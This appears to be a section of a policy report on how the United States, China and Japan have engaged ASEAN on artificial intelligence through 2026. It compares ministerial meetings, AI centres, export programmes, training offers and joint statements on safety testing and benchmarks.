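In November 2025 Cory argued that the United States should send higher-ranking officials to talk to ASEAN about AI. A State Department official had usually led the US side, while China dealt with ASEAN at ministerial level. Cory suggested sending the commerce secretary or Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

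Six months later the administration held higher-level talks, though not quite at that level. On 20 May 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment, hosted the first ASEAN-US roundtable of AI ministers alongside a technology conference in Singapore. ASEAN's digital ministers attended, along with the bloc's deputy secretary-general for economic affairs and senior representatives of American companies, according to VietnamPlus' *US, ASEAN hold first ministerial meeting on artificial intelligence* (2026). The State Department presented the meeting as the start of the lead-up to 2027, when the two sides will mark 50 years of formal relations with Singapore as ASEAN chair.

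At the meeting, Helberg presented Pax Silica, a US-led programme to secure supply chains for AI, chips and minerals among chosen partners. He also discussed joint investments in Southeast Asia and "vulnerabilities" related to AI. He could have meant dangers in AI systems themselves, but since he was also discussing supply chains and investment, he may equally have meant dependence on China. The ministers and companies then discussed research, small businesses' use of AI, and how the US AI export programme could help ASEAN governments develop their AI policies. VietnamPlus reports an exchange of views but mentions no joint text or new money.

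The Commerce Department's export programme promotes "full-stack" packages, in which a customer buys AI chips, cloud services, models and applications together from American suppliers. Kratsios says its goal is to help partners "build their own sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology. Cory asks whether customers will have to take the whole package or can combine parts of it with local products. ASEAN governments generally want to buy from several powers and develop some of their own technology, so a fixed package would deter many of them.

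An export programme is a slightly odd source of AI policy advice for governments. A ministry in Vientiane or Phnom Penh may well need the help, and American companies know the technology better than almost anyone. But they also want to sell it and have an interest in light rules. A ministry that took such advice would be wise to get a second opinion, perhaps from Singapore's institute or from ASEAN's safety network once it opens.

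Unlike the 2024 statement, neither Pax Silica nor the export programme needs ASEAN's consensus. The US government can choose its partners one at a time, and American companies can sell to any member that wants to buy. This is much faster than negotiating with eleven governments at once, but it gives the bloc less say over the terms. A small member negotiating alone also has less bargaining power than ASEAN as a whole.

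### What the leaders adopted in Manila

Trump landed in Manila on 17 November 2026, after missing all of ASEAN's own summit. A diplomatic source told The Straits Times that the Philippine hosts had moved the dates by a few days to suit him. Sharon See (2026) reports in *Trump wants to make a pitch for the US in ASEAN* that the hosts then asked the other leaders to stay for a special session after the closing ceremony.

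President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said an "immediate result" of that session was the adoption of ten principles for partnerships between governments and private companies to tackle online scams (Nuval, 2026, *Adoption of anti-scam principles key outcome of ASEAN-US Summit*). The leaders agreed to treat scams as a regional priority, work together across borders, involve companies and civil society, and promote transparency and accountability.

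These principles went through much the same process as the AI statement two years before. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed them in January 2026, and the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Endorses New Guidelines* (2026) describes them as "U.S.-led". In July the United States proposed that the leaders adopt a statement on them, and the leaders adopted one in November. The United States can therefore still obtain a joint text from ASEAN within a year, but in 2026 it chose to ask for one on scams.

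Scammers can misuse AI to write convincing messages or imitate a relative's voice, but none of the points that Nuval lists from the statement concerns the AI systems themselves. The East Asia Summit, which includes the United States and China, issued its own statement on scams the same day. In *Southeast Asian leaders, with US and Chinese counterparts, will renew alarm*, Gomez (2026) reported that the leaders acknowledged in a draft of that statement that criminals were exploiting "digital and other advanced technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI without naming it.

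Marcos also announced that the leaders had adopted a "comprehensive work plan", almost certainly the one they had ordered in 2025. Any commitment on AI would most likely be in this plan, since the vision statement behind it mentions AI. If its drafters followed that statement's headings, they treated AI as an economic subject. Nothing in the press accounts of the summit suggests an agreement on testing models or reporting incidents, and See contrasts the anti-scam deal with the lack of agreements on "AI concerns".

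See calls the deal "relatively low-priority", which seems unfair given the harm scams cause. Nuval cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that people in Asia lost $136.5 billion to scams in the past year. Cooperation on scams is also more practical than anything the two sides have done on AI safety. ASEAN is developing a "traceback" system, which the United States supports, to help its members find the source of fraudulent calls and text messages. Senior police and security officials have a joint work plan for 2026 to 2029 with online scams as a main focus. ASEAN and the United States could adapt some of this for AI, for instance by exchanging information on serious incidents, but they have not announced any plan to do so.

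The clearest AI news that day came from another meeting, the first summit in two years of the Quad, where Trump met the leaders of the other three members, Australia, India and Japan. He said the group would launch an AI accelerator and spend more than $85 million to widen access to "trusted AI ecosystems" across the Indo-Pacific, according to reports. Some of that money may well go to Southeast Asia, but no ASEAN member belongs to the Quad, so the four governments can decide how to spend it without asking the bloc.

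### Trusted suppliers as a form of security

American officials would dispute that they have neglected security. A government that runs its hospitals or tax office on AI depends on whoever supplies the chips, stores the data and updates the models. A supplier under a hostile state's influence could pass on the data or stop the service during a crisis. On this view, buying from trusted companies protects a country, and so does spreading the production of chips and minerals across several friendly countries, as Pax Silica is meant to do. Investment also helps, because it gives the supplier something to lose if the relationship breaks down.

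Cory also criticises the United States for spending the Biden years agreeing on principles with ASEAN, which won goodwill, while China built things that people in the region could see and use. He wants American agencies and companies to do more practical work of this kind, including a joint programme on AI for cybersecurity. He also wants them to show why customers should trust American AI. For example, independent auditors could certify how cloud companies handle data, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, could help explain the safeguards.

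Much of this is persuasive. Dependence on a foreign supplier is a real danger, and the leaders did very little about it in 2024. Audits would also give ASEAN governments more assurance than a promise. But a trusted supplier can still sell a model that malfunctions or that criminals misuse. The safety institutes' own multilingual tests found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and one of the two models they tested was Google's. A Thai or Burmese ministry that buys an American model will still need to know how it behaves in Thai or Burmese, and the full-stack offer, as officials have described it so far, includes nothing that would provide that information.

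Cory, who favours closer ties, acknowledges that potential customers worry that the United States could cut off their access to computing power, and that American tariffs have made the country look less reliable. On the eve of Trump's arrival, the US government issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of AI servers in five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia. Joanne Lin of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore did not expect ASEAN countries to have to choose outright between the United States and China. But she told The Straits Times that the space for "technological neutrality" was shrinking, because chips, cloud services and applications are hard to separate from wider alliances.

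It is also uncertain whether Washington will follow through. Kevin Chen of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore expected governments in the region to be "more guarded", since the new Democratic majorities in Congress could hinder or distract Trump. American direct investment in ASEAN fell from $34.18 billion in 2024 to $28.65 billion in 2025, according to preliminary figures from the ASEAN Secretariat. The 2025 figure covers every industry and predates any effect from most of the Pax Silica projects, so the fall does not show that the strategy has failed.

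Opposition in the Philippines has been more direct. The country is due to host a flagship Pax Silica project, a 1,620-hectare AI manufacturing hub north of Manila. The hub could displace Indigenous families, and much of the uproar around the November summit was about Pax Silica, according to The Jakarta Post's *Global powers converge on Manila as ASEAN summit kicks off* (2026). The Business Times' *Trump meets regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit* (2026) reported that demonstrators gathered in Manila as Trump arrived for his meetings.

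The dispute over the hub is about land and has little to do with what AI models can do, but it exposes a weakness in the American argument. The United States counts a new factory as a gain in security without considering the families who may have to move to make room for it. In 2024 the leaders affirmed the importance of human rights "throughout the life cycle of AI systems". If that cycle includes making the hardware, the families have a fair claim under the statement, but they have no way to pursue it because the leaders only affirmed the principle and set up no procedure for complaints.

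## China and ASEAN: ministers' roundtables, centres and training

China's talks with ASEAN have produced more visible results than America's. Between September 2025 and May 2026, Chinese authorities launched AI centres for the region in Nanning and Beijing, and in November 2026 the two sides named 2027 their year of AI cooperation. Nearly all of this is about using AI. Safety was the official theme of one meeting, a ministers' roundtable in Nanning in September 2026, but the initiative on AI ethics and safety issued there was most likely a Chinese offer rather than a joint commitment.

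### Four channels to ASEAN

Several Chinese authorities talk to ASEAN about AI, each with its own meetings and projects.

| Channel | Main Chinese bodies | Main results on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly leaders' summit | The premier and the foreign ministry | The 2027 year of AI cooperation |
| Digital ministers' meeting | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The digital plan for 2026–2030, yearly work plans and the Beijing centre |
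| AI ministers' roundtable | The state planning commission and the Guangxi regional government in 2025; Guangxi's leaders and the internet regulator in 2026 | The Nanning application centre and the ethics and safety initiative |
| Science and technology forum | Guangxi's science department and a technology transfer centre | A yearly AI forum and a proposed innovation centre |

The general plan of action for 2026–2030 from China's foreign ministry, *中国—东盟全面战略伙伴关系行动计划（2026—2030）*, provides for the summit, a foreign ministers' meeting and regular talks between senior officials. Under the plan, each government acts within its own laws and policies.

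The industry ministry has the fullest AI programme. It goes back to a leaders' statement on a "sustainable and inclusive digital ecosystem" from the Vientiane summit on 10 October 2024. ASEAN and the United States adopted a leaders' statement on AI the next day. In the opening lines of the 10 October statement, the leaders present an open and secure digital ecosystem as a way to speed up economic and social development (ASEAN, 2024).

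On 16 January 2026 the digital ministers met in Hanoi and adopted a five-year plan for building that ecosystem by 2030. It covers policy dialogue, digital infrastructure and new uses of emerging technologies, according to Ma (2026). The ministers also approved a 2026 work plan, under which the two sides would set up a Digital Academy and an AI industry innovation centre within the year and hold more exchanges on infrastructure, open-source technology and digital security. Lingua Sinica's *China-ASEAN Digital Academy and AI Industry Innovation Center Announced* lists training digital specialists and promoting open-source AI among the aims of the five-year plan.

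This was quick for ASEAN. Premier Li Qiang offered the academy and an AI "cooperation platform" at the October 2025 summit, CGTN (2025) reported. Less than three months later, the ministers put the academy and the centre into a work plan, and the centre held its opening ceremony in May. The United States and ASEAN took more than a year to write the work plan that their leaders also ordered in October 2025. China's task was easier because it could open a centre in its own capital without asking eleven governments to agree on a site.

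The science channel is even more commercial. Its AI forum drew more than 700 officials, researchers, entrepreneurs and investors to Nanning on 16 September 2026, according to the press release *Fourth Forum on China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Successfully Held in Nanning* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026). Participants discussed AI-controlled robots and other machines, AI in finance, and the circulation of data.

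### The Nanning roundtables

The first AI ministers' roundtable took place on 18 September 2025 in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, a Chinese region that borders Vietnam. The regional government and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning body, hosted it during the China-ASEAN Expo, a yearly trade fair. According to Xinhua's *China-ASEAN AI application center construction officially launched* (2025), an "AI Plus" initiative and a permanent mechanism for ministers to cooperate on AI were announced at the meeting.

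It is doubtful whether ASEAN agreed to either at that point. *China, ASEAN pledge to strengthen AI cooperation* (Liu and Shi, 2025) reports that participants "proposed" them, and ten months later China was still asking ASEAN's foreign ministers to adopt an "AI+" initiative. The ASEAN speakers were mostly interested in development. An Indonesian diplomat said his country needed digital infrastructure, funding and skilled workers, and that cooperation with China was "the key" to getting them. Cambodia's representative hoped to draw on Chinese expertise as the country added AI to its digital plans.

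The roundtable met again on 17 September 2026 under a new theme, roughly "discussing AI governance together, creating a safe future together". The Chinese word for "safe" also means "secure", so the theme could cover anything from faulty models to stolen data. Officials from China and all eleven ASEAN states attended, along with ASEAN diplomats and representatives of companies, research institutes and financial institutions, according to *2026中国—东盟人工智能部长圆桌会议在南宁举行* (2026), a short report from the business outlet Yicai (第一财经). Chen Gang, Guangxi's Communist Party secretary, spoke and moderated the discussion.

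The main speakers in press reports ranked below full ministers, despite the meeting's title. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, sent a deputy director, Wang Jingtao. Vietnam sent a deputy minister, Singapore a senior minister of state and Thailand the head of its Big Data Institute. Officials at this level can compare policies and arrange projects, but usually need their governments' approval before accepting a new commitment.

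Wang made four proposals, according to 中新社's *2026中国—东盟人工智能部长圆桌会议在南宁举行* (2026), a report from the state-run China News Service:

- encourage open-source AI and openness to help industries innovate;
- spread the benefits of AI and narrow the digital divide;
- keep AI safe and controllable;
- cooperate multilaterally to build a fair system of governance.

Only the third is mainly about safety, and the news agency gave no details of how governments would carry it out. Wang also recommended two Chinese documents as "public goods", meaning that other countries are free to use them. One was China's AI safety governance framework. The regulator's side had published its third version on 14 September, with an updated list of risks and recommended responses. The other was a set of guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, which China's cybersecurity standards committee had released in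 Nanning in May. World Internet Conference (2026) describes the guidelines as a "principle-based and reference technical document" for developers, service providers and users. ASEAN already has its own voluntary guide for much the same readers.

Vietnam made the most specific request on safety. Its deputy minister for science and technology, Hoàng Minh, asked for three kinds of cooperation, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le Vietnam s'engage avec la Chine et l'ASEAN* (2026). He wanted governments to exchange experience on AI policy, partly through ASEAN's existing guide. He wanted research institutes, universities and companies to work together on studying, testing and evaluating the safety of AI, taking account of languages and cultures. He also asked for training, including help for small businesses to use AI safely. His condition was that cooperation should respect each country's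 sovereignty and laws. Vietnam was not hostile to Chinese leadership on AI; two months earlier, it had signed the founding agreement of WAICO, the Shanghai-based intergovernmental body.

Singapore's representative, Low Yen Ling, called for more exchange between regulators and said Singapore and China had already set up a dialogue on digital policy. Singapore wanted more AI cooperation in 2027, when it would chair ASEAN, to turn the technology's potential into economic growth. Tiranee Achalakul of Thailand's Big Data Institute asked for help with training and with designing a market for data. Thailand has already started a project to build Thai language models and set up a centre for AI governance.

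Chen compared the task of governments to driving with both an accelerator and a brake. According to 政知见's *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展，要学会既‘踩油门’又‘踩刹车’* (2026), an article from a Chinese political news column, the meeting reached five points of consensus. The article gives only one of them, that countries should not give up developing AI because of its risks. Chen named deepfakes, leaks of private data and biased algorithms as problems that governments needed to solve together.

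These are real harms, but Chinese officials had spoken more directly about frontier AI that same week. On 15 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that measures to prevent loss of control needed timely improvement as the technology advanced. He was answering a reporter's question, shortly after the head of Anthropic had called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Press accounts of the roundtable two days later do not mention anyone raising loss of control.

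### Who issued the ethics and safety initiative?

At the roundtable, the organisers released what China News Service calls an initiative on AI ethics and safety cooperation "aimed at ASEAN". No full text appears to be public, so it is unclear what governments are being asked to do or exactly which Chinese body wrote the initiative.

China most likely issued the initiative without a formal endorsement from ASEAN. Neither of the Chinese reports names a government that endorsed it, and "aimed at ASEAN" would be an odd way to describe a text that ASEAN's members had adopted. Chinese state media would have had good reason to report the support of eleven governments. The Vietnamese state news agency's account, carried by Le Courrier du Vietnam, mentioned a new data working group launched at the same meeting but not the initiative. The initiative was also missing from Xinhua's list of summit documents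 two months later, although that list may be incomplete.

ASEAN officials may still have seen or commented on a draft. They attended the meeting where the text was released, and none is known to have objected. But attending a meeting does not bind a government, and ASEAN would normally endorse a text by consensus among its digital ministers or leaders.

An earlier Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *China's Initiative on Deepening China-ASEAN Cooperation on Digital Governance* (2026), gives some idea of what such an initiative might contain. Its three clauses on AI each cover what China "will" do or "stands ready" to do. China offers to work with ASEAN countries on responding to potential risks, standards for managing them, and laws, in order to prevent "the misuse of AI technologies". It would encourage Chinese companies and universities to make technical standards compatible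 with those in Southeast Asia. It would also coordinate positions with ASEAN countries at the United Nations.

The clause on misuse is closer to AI safety in the strict sense than most of what the United States and ASEAN agreed on in 2024. The text also contains practical offers on cybersecurity, such as a platform for sharing threat information and a Chinese system that uses AI to detect phishing. But these are offers from one side. The AI clauses include no deadline, budget or joint test, and no ASEAN government has to reply to them.

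The organisers of the roundtable also presented AI safety products, industry solutions and a collection of case studies, and unveiled a China-ASEAN AI academy and a committee on data cooperation under the World Data Organization. A ministry in Phnom Penh may well find a safety product useful, but it would also need someone other than the seller to check whether the product works. Vietnam had asked for this sort of testing.

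### Two centres in Nanning

The 2025 roundtable led to the China-ASEAN Countries Artificial Intelligence Application Cooperation Center. The planning commission said the centre would build AI infrastructure, offer open-source platforms and train people. Guangxi plans to complete it by 2028.

By August 2026 the centre and its industrial parks had signed up 102 Chinese AI projects, and 19 foreign-invested AI companies had moved in, according to the Xinhua article *AI拓展中国—东盟产业协作新空间* (覃, 田 and 黄, 2026). Organisers signed another 21 projects at the September expo, in fields such as computing, chips and robots. These progress figures count business deals, so it is hard to know how many of the projects are running or how many help people in Southeast Asia. The published tasks do not include testing models for dangerous abilities.

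Nanning has a second centre with a similar name, the China-ASEAN AI Innovation Cooperation Center. By the end of August 2025, before the roundtable launched the application centre, it had signed 51 Chinese and 16 ASEAN projects, according to China Daily's *China-ASEAN AI Center secures over 60 projects* (2025). Guangxi gave it a core zone of 7.78 square kilometres. China Daily's *Exhibition Center of China-ASEAN AI center starts construction* (2025) describes a building of about 19,000 square metres with an exhibition hall, a "smart factory" and a training base for ASEAN.

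ASEAN was slower to approve the innovation centre. When its science committee attended a forum in Nanning in September 2025, it recorded the centre as "proposed" by China and left it for further review, according to ASEAN. By then, Guangxi had been signing up companies under the centre's name for some time. By July 2026, the foreign ministers of ASEAN and China counted two AI centres as existing, probably meaning these two. China can thus start a project at home and ask for ASEAN's approval later. This avoids long negotiations but leaves ASEAN little say over what the centre is for.

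### The Beijing centre

The China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center opened in Beijing on 24 May 2026 under the industry ministry. Ke Jixin, a vice minister, and Kao Kim Hourn, ASEAN's secretary-general, spoke at the ceremony, which the ministry organised with its research academy. SESEC's *New China-ASEAN AI Cooperation Mechanism Launched in Beijing* (2026) lists four tasks for the centre: research on industrial uses of AI, links between companies and investors, AI governance, and training and infrastructure for the region. The governance task is to coordinate technical standards and develop "governance tools".

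Neither the ministry nor ASEAN appears to have published the centre's budget or staff numbers. It is also slightly unclear whether the centre was fully operating after the ceremony. In July the two sides' foreign ministers still looked forward to its establishment within the year, though they may have been using wording that officials had drafted before May.

At the opening, the head of ASEAN's secretariat said that ASEAN and China "must move beyond the issue of AI governance principles" and focus on using AI on a large scale (Kao, 2026, *Opening Remarks, China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center*). He hoped for cheap language models suited to ASEAN's needs and for better public services, and expected AI to add nearly a trillion US dollars to the region's economy by 2030. He was asking for much the same thing as China's industry ministry.

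In the one proposal directly linked to safety, Kao suggested that ASEAN AI SAFE, the bloc's planned safety network, could support the centre through "regulatory sandbox cooperation". This would help to "test AI model compliance" and build a governance framework that ASEAN and China both accept.

A sandbox could be valuable, but that depends on which rules the models have to meet. One based on Vietnam's AI law would test for different things than one based on Singapore's voluntary framework or on Chinese standards. A model could comply with any of these and still be able to help with a cyberattack. Until the safety network opens, the centre also has no regional partner to run a sandbox with.

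ASEAN Beat's *The ASEAN-China AI Center* (2026) raises two concerns about the Beijing centre. Joint research and shared data could speed up the spread of AI agents that run disinformation campaigns across borders, and ASEAN's guide offers little advice on agents. China's preference for state control and social stability could also influence the standards that the centre helps to write. The disinformation concern is speculative. ASEAN Beat notes that recent campaigns against Singapore's leaders had no connection to the centre, and people can misuse American agents in the same way. The concern about standards is more solid, because setting them is one of the centre's official tasks and the industry ministry is in charge. If ASEAN's working group on AI governance wants a say in the standards, it should ask before the first drafts appear.

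### Training and the 2027 year of AI cooperation

ASEAN governments ask for training more often than any other kind of help, and China has several programmes. In January 2026, more than 100 officials, academics and other representatives from China and ASEAN countries attended a course and seminar on AI technology and governance in Kuala Lumpur (Cheng, 2026, *Sino-ASEAN ties seen as key to forging inclusive AI*). The Beijing centre is to train officials, company employees and foreign students. There are also the Digital Academy in the January work plan and the AI academy that the organisers unveiled in Nanning, but it is unclear how the two will divide the work.

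At the summit in Manila on 16 November 2026, Li said the Digital Academy would offer ASEAN countries 100 full scholarships in 2027, or about nine for each member if China divides them equally. In the same speech, Li offered to train 1,000 specialists in maternal and child health over three years. Li did not say who could apply for the scholarships or what they would study. The scholarships would make a real difference to a small agency in Laos or Timor-Leste if some went to regulators, but would do less for safety if they all went to programmers.

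Li also promised to make the 2027 year of AI cooperation a success and suggested looking into links with ASEAN's new digital economy agreement. He did not mention AI safety in the speech. Xinhua reported that ASEAN's leaders listed AI among the areas where they wanted closer cooperation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, spoke of "practical cooperation" in AI and other digital fields, according to the headline of CNA's *Practical cooperation in digital domain, AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN, China* (2026).

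Neither China nor ASEAN appears to have published a programme for the year yet. The first signs suggest it will focus on business. A week after the summit, officials, diplomats and companies from both sides met in Chongqing to open "China-ASEAN Week". 梁 and 程 (2026), in *2026中国—东盟周举行高端对话会 聚焦AI合作新空间*, report that the meeting discussed new opportunities for economic cooperation, with AI driving the digital and green transitions. Xu Liping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also expected progress on governance, but told Global Times that ASEAN countries could take part in China's efforts to build international AI governance, which would leave China to set the direction.

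### Relying on Chinese models

Many developers in Southeast Asia have practical reasons to choose Chinese AI. The leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and adapt them, and some are very large. According to The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South*, DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters (the values a model learns in training), compared with 31 billion for Google's open model Gemma 4. Larger models can usually handle more complex tasks, though they are not always better. Tze Jin Shee of Entermind AI, a Malaysian consultancy, told the magazine that "we want the biggest model" and that Western developers offered no open model to match it at the time.

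Some projects combine Chinese models with Chinese hardware. In 2025 the Malaysian company Skyvast presented what it called the country's first "sovereign, full stack AI infrastructure". It ran on Huawei's Ascend chips and DeepSeek's model, and the company planned to expand it to more than 3,000 chips by 2026, according to The Diplomat's *Coded Dependence* (2025). A Malaysian owner can decide who uses such a system and where the data stays, but still needs Huawei for new chips and DeepSeek for new versions of the model.

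Open models reduce the risk of losing access. Once a hospital in Jakarta has downloaded one and runs it on local servers, the developer cannot switch it off, as it could with a cloud service. But the hospital also takes on the model's faults, and unless it can test for them, it will know little about the model it depends on.

Analysts who worry about dependence mostly want ASEAN to bargain better, and few suggest avoiding China. Forbes and Maughan (2026), in *ASEAN must strike a balanced AI relationship with China*, advise governments to buy AI infrastructure from several countries, invest in their own abilities, and use the region's data and its appeal as a location to get better terms. *As the US and China compete*, a Malaysian university commentary, welcomes Chinese training and technology transfer but warns against replacing dependence on the United States with dependence on China. It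 recommends keeping alternatives available, such as regional computing power and multilingual models.

Building an alternative to Chinese models is expensive. Singapore reportedly spent 52 million US dollars on its SEA-LION models, eight times what DeepSeek claimed to have spent, according to Fulcrum's *China's Open Source Revolution in Generative AI*. The comparison is a bit unfair to Singapore, because DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run of one model. Even so, Cambodia or Laos could not easily justify such a programme when a Chinese model is free. Adapting an open model to Khmer or Lao is a more realistic way for them to gain some independence, and Chinese engineers could help.

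### Building a market or answering requests?

There is plenty of evidence that China is building a market for AI in ASEAN. Guangxi's strategy is to attract technology from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, adapt it there and sell it for use in ASEAN countries. 政知见 presents this as a way for a less advanced region to catch up with the rest of China. At the September 2026 expo, more than 70 companies offered over 500 products in an "AI mall" where visitors could order on the spot. The head of the expo's secretariat said that AI had been on display the year before and was now for sale. In May, Chinese organisations including the chip designer Moore Threads and the telecoms company ZTE had founded an AI industry alliance with 55 members. Chinascope (2026) reports that the alliance plans to use the ministers' roundtable, whose theme was a safe future, to promote AI applications and the mutual recognition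 of standards.

But ASEAN governments have asked for much of what China is selling. The expo's organisers published 14 problems from seven ASEAN countries for Chinese teams to solve. Laos wanted drones to inspect airport runways, and Indonesia wanted a system to inspect its motorways. An official at the Lao civil aviation authority told 覃 and colleagues that Laos used to listen passively to sales presentations and could now describe its own needs. This is an improvement for a small buyer, even though the organisers invited only Chinese teams to respond.

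Some of the results also look useful. In Laos, a model from China Southern Power Grid marked about 3,600 defects in 26,000 drone images of four power lines, according to the same Xinhua report. A Lao inspector said the system analysed more than a thousand images in a few minutes. In Malaysia, a Chinese-led project cut the time to count the fruit on a durian tree from about 300 seconds to three. Xinhua has an interest in good news, and the report does not give the number of false alarms or missed defects. A missed defect in a power grid is a safety problem in the ordinary sense, so independent checks would matter here as well.

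China has presented most of these projects as application centres, industry centres and trade fairs, so the charge that it is building a market "under the name of safety" is too broad. The charge fits the 2026 roundtable better, because its theme was safety but its known results were mainly products, training and an initiative with no known ASEAN signatories. Officials there also discussed regulation, and Singapore and Vietnam asked for exchanges that could improve it.

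Noor (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that decades of contact give ASEAN and China a good basis for closer digital cooperation, provided the cooperation avoids repeating old patterns of extraction. Joint safety testing, which Vietnam has requested, would be a good place to start. Because DeepSeek's models are open, researchers in Hanoi, Singapore and Beijing could download the same model and run multilingual tests on it like those of the safety institutes. By early December 2026, neither China nor ASEAN had announced such a test for the year of AI cooperation.

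## Japan and ASEAN, with South Korea, India and the European Union compared

Japan's joint texts with ASEAN go further on AI testing than ASEAN's joint texts with the United States or China. In January 2026 Japan's communications minister and ASEAN's digital ministers agreed to work on safety benchmarks and methods for evaluating AI. In November the two sides launched a partnership with "safety and security" in its name. Both are still mostly plans. South Korea, India and the European Union have each promised ASEAN less on safety than Japan has, although, like Japan, they are not main parties to the US-China contest.

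### Sixteen articles from Hanoi

Japan and ASEAN's digital ministers adopted their joint statement in Hanoi on 15 January 2026. Japan's communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, had proposed it, according to Adnkronos' *Japan, ASEAN Agree to Cooperate on AI Development*. The statement has the same title as the 2024 ASEAN-US statement, which leaders adopted. Digital ministers rank below leaders, but they are better placed to see that the statement is carried out because the Working Group on AI Governance reports to their senior officials.

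Three of the sixteen articles in the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) are under the heading of governance. In article 2, the ministers promise to strengthen the safety of AI systems, using ASEAN's two guides and the Hiroshima code of conduct, among other documents. They plan to share experience of risk-based rules, which are stricter where a mistake would do more harm, and they single out health care, education, finance and public administration.

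Article 3 is about making the rules of ASEAN and Japan "interoperable", meaning that a company that follows one framework should not have to start from scratch to follow the other. The ministers also agree to cooperate on AI safety through the working group and through ASEAN AI SAFE, the bloc's planned safety network. In article 4 they promise to explore links with two wider groups, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence.

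The most useful promise on safety is in article 6, on AI development and digital infrastructure. Japan and the working group are to deepen their cooperation on "AI testing, AI safety benchmarks and evaluation methodologies", partly through an ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. The methodology covers how the test is run, such as who grades the answers and in which languages. If officials in Bangkok and Jakarta used the same benchmark and methodology, they could compare results and would not each have to test everything.

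The ministers did not say which models they wanted to test, or for what. A safety benchmark can measure how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice or whether a model can break into a computer network, but only the second kind of test would be of much use in assessing the dangers of frontier models.

Article 7 adds a "Partnership Programme" with ASEAN AI SAFE, which "focuses on capacity building". Japan's named link to the network is therefore mainly about training, while testing goes through the working group. This division may have been lucky, because the working group could start at once and the network had not yet opened.

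### Matching the Hiroshima code to ASEAN's guides

Japan brought to these talks its rules from the Hiroshima AI Process, which it started in May 2023 while chairing the G7 group of large advanced economies. Later that year, G7 leaders endorsed the results, which include guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under these, developers should look for and reduce risks before releasing a system, watch for and report incidents afterwards, invest in security, and help people recognise content made by AI.

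Under Articles 3 and 6, officials are responsible for mapping this code onto ASEAN's guides. This usually involves checking each item in one document for an equivalent in the other and noting where the match is partial or missing. Some matches are easy to find. Incident reporting appears in the Hiroshima principles and is a heading in ASEAN's guide on generative AI, and the search for risks before release corresponds roughly to that guide's "testing and assurance". Other items will be harder to match, because the code is for developers and the generative AI guide is mainly for governments.

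A finished map would show a company that follows the Hiroshima code how much of ASEAN's guidance it already meets. It could also show ASEAN where its guides lack detail on the most advanced systems. The ministers want to include Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, so Japanese companies selling in Southeast Asia would probably benefit first.

Japan and ASEAN gave their officials the task of mapping the Hiroshima code to another voluntary document, whereas the American statement had only cited the code. The mapping creates no duties. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026* (2026) lists it among the year's activities but sets no date for finishing it.

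Article 4 looks oddly cautious beside the same plan. The ministers agreed only to "explore potential engagement" between ASEAN members and the Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the Hiroshima Process. By the end of 2025, the group had 60 member countries and regions, including nine of ASEAN's eleven members, all but Myanmar and Timor-Leste. The caution may reflect their absence, since a text for the whole bloc cannot easily assume that everyone has joined. Membership requires little of governments in any case. Japan's main plan for the group in 2026 was an in-person meeting in March, where members would share what they knew about the process.

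### What changed from the American text

The ministers mostly changed details and reused much of the 2024 language, including the promise to protect people from discrimination, bias and misuse.

| Subject | US-ASEAN leaders, October 2024 | Japan-ASEAN digital ministers, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for making AI safer | Secure information networks and cybersecurity | Testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods |
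| ASEAN bodies to work with on AI | Working Group on AI Governance | The same working group and ASEAN AI SAFE |
| Technology transfer | "Voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms" | Cooperation, without either condition |
| Human rights | Affirmed | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control over AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Deadlines, budget or checks | None | None |

Part of Japan's advantage is timing. American negotiators could not have named the safety network or the generative AI guide in October 2024, because ASEAN's digital ministers did not endorse either until January 2025. Another country drafting a statement in 2026 would have had the same material as Japan.

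The United States could have proposed joint model testing to all of ASEAN, as Japan did. It knew how to do this work because the American and Singaporean institutes were preparing to test a model together at the time of the 2024 statement.

The Japanese text is weaker on rights than the 2024 leaders' text. The leaders affirmed human rights, while the ministers promised to respect "human-centricity" throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and human rights do not appear in any of the sixteen articles. This weakens the position of anyone who might want to object to how a government uses AI, but only slightly, because the 2024 text had no complaints procedure.

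The lack of conditions on technology transfer matters less than it seems, because Japanese companies own most of the relevant technology and a minister's promise to "cooperate" does not oblige them to transfer it.

### Co-creation and language models

The January statement grew out of a broader offer that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made at the summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. She proposed a joint AI initiative to address training and other needs, and called for more joint research on AI, quantum computing and semiconductors, according to Adnkronos' *Takaichi Vows to Enhance Security, AI Cooperation with ASEAN* (2025). Japan calls the proposed program the AI Co-Creation Initiative.

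*ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out the initiative's four pillars on a single page. Under the first, Japanese and Southeast Asian partners would develop AI to address social problems, partly through the private-sector projects of JICA, Japan's aid agency. The second covers AI strategies, laws and the Friends Group, and the third covers training and AI security. The fourth covers infrastructure, including research on AI models that suit local languages and cultures.

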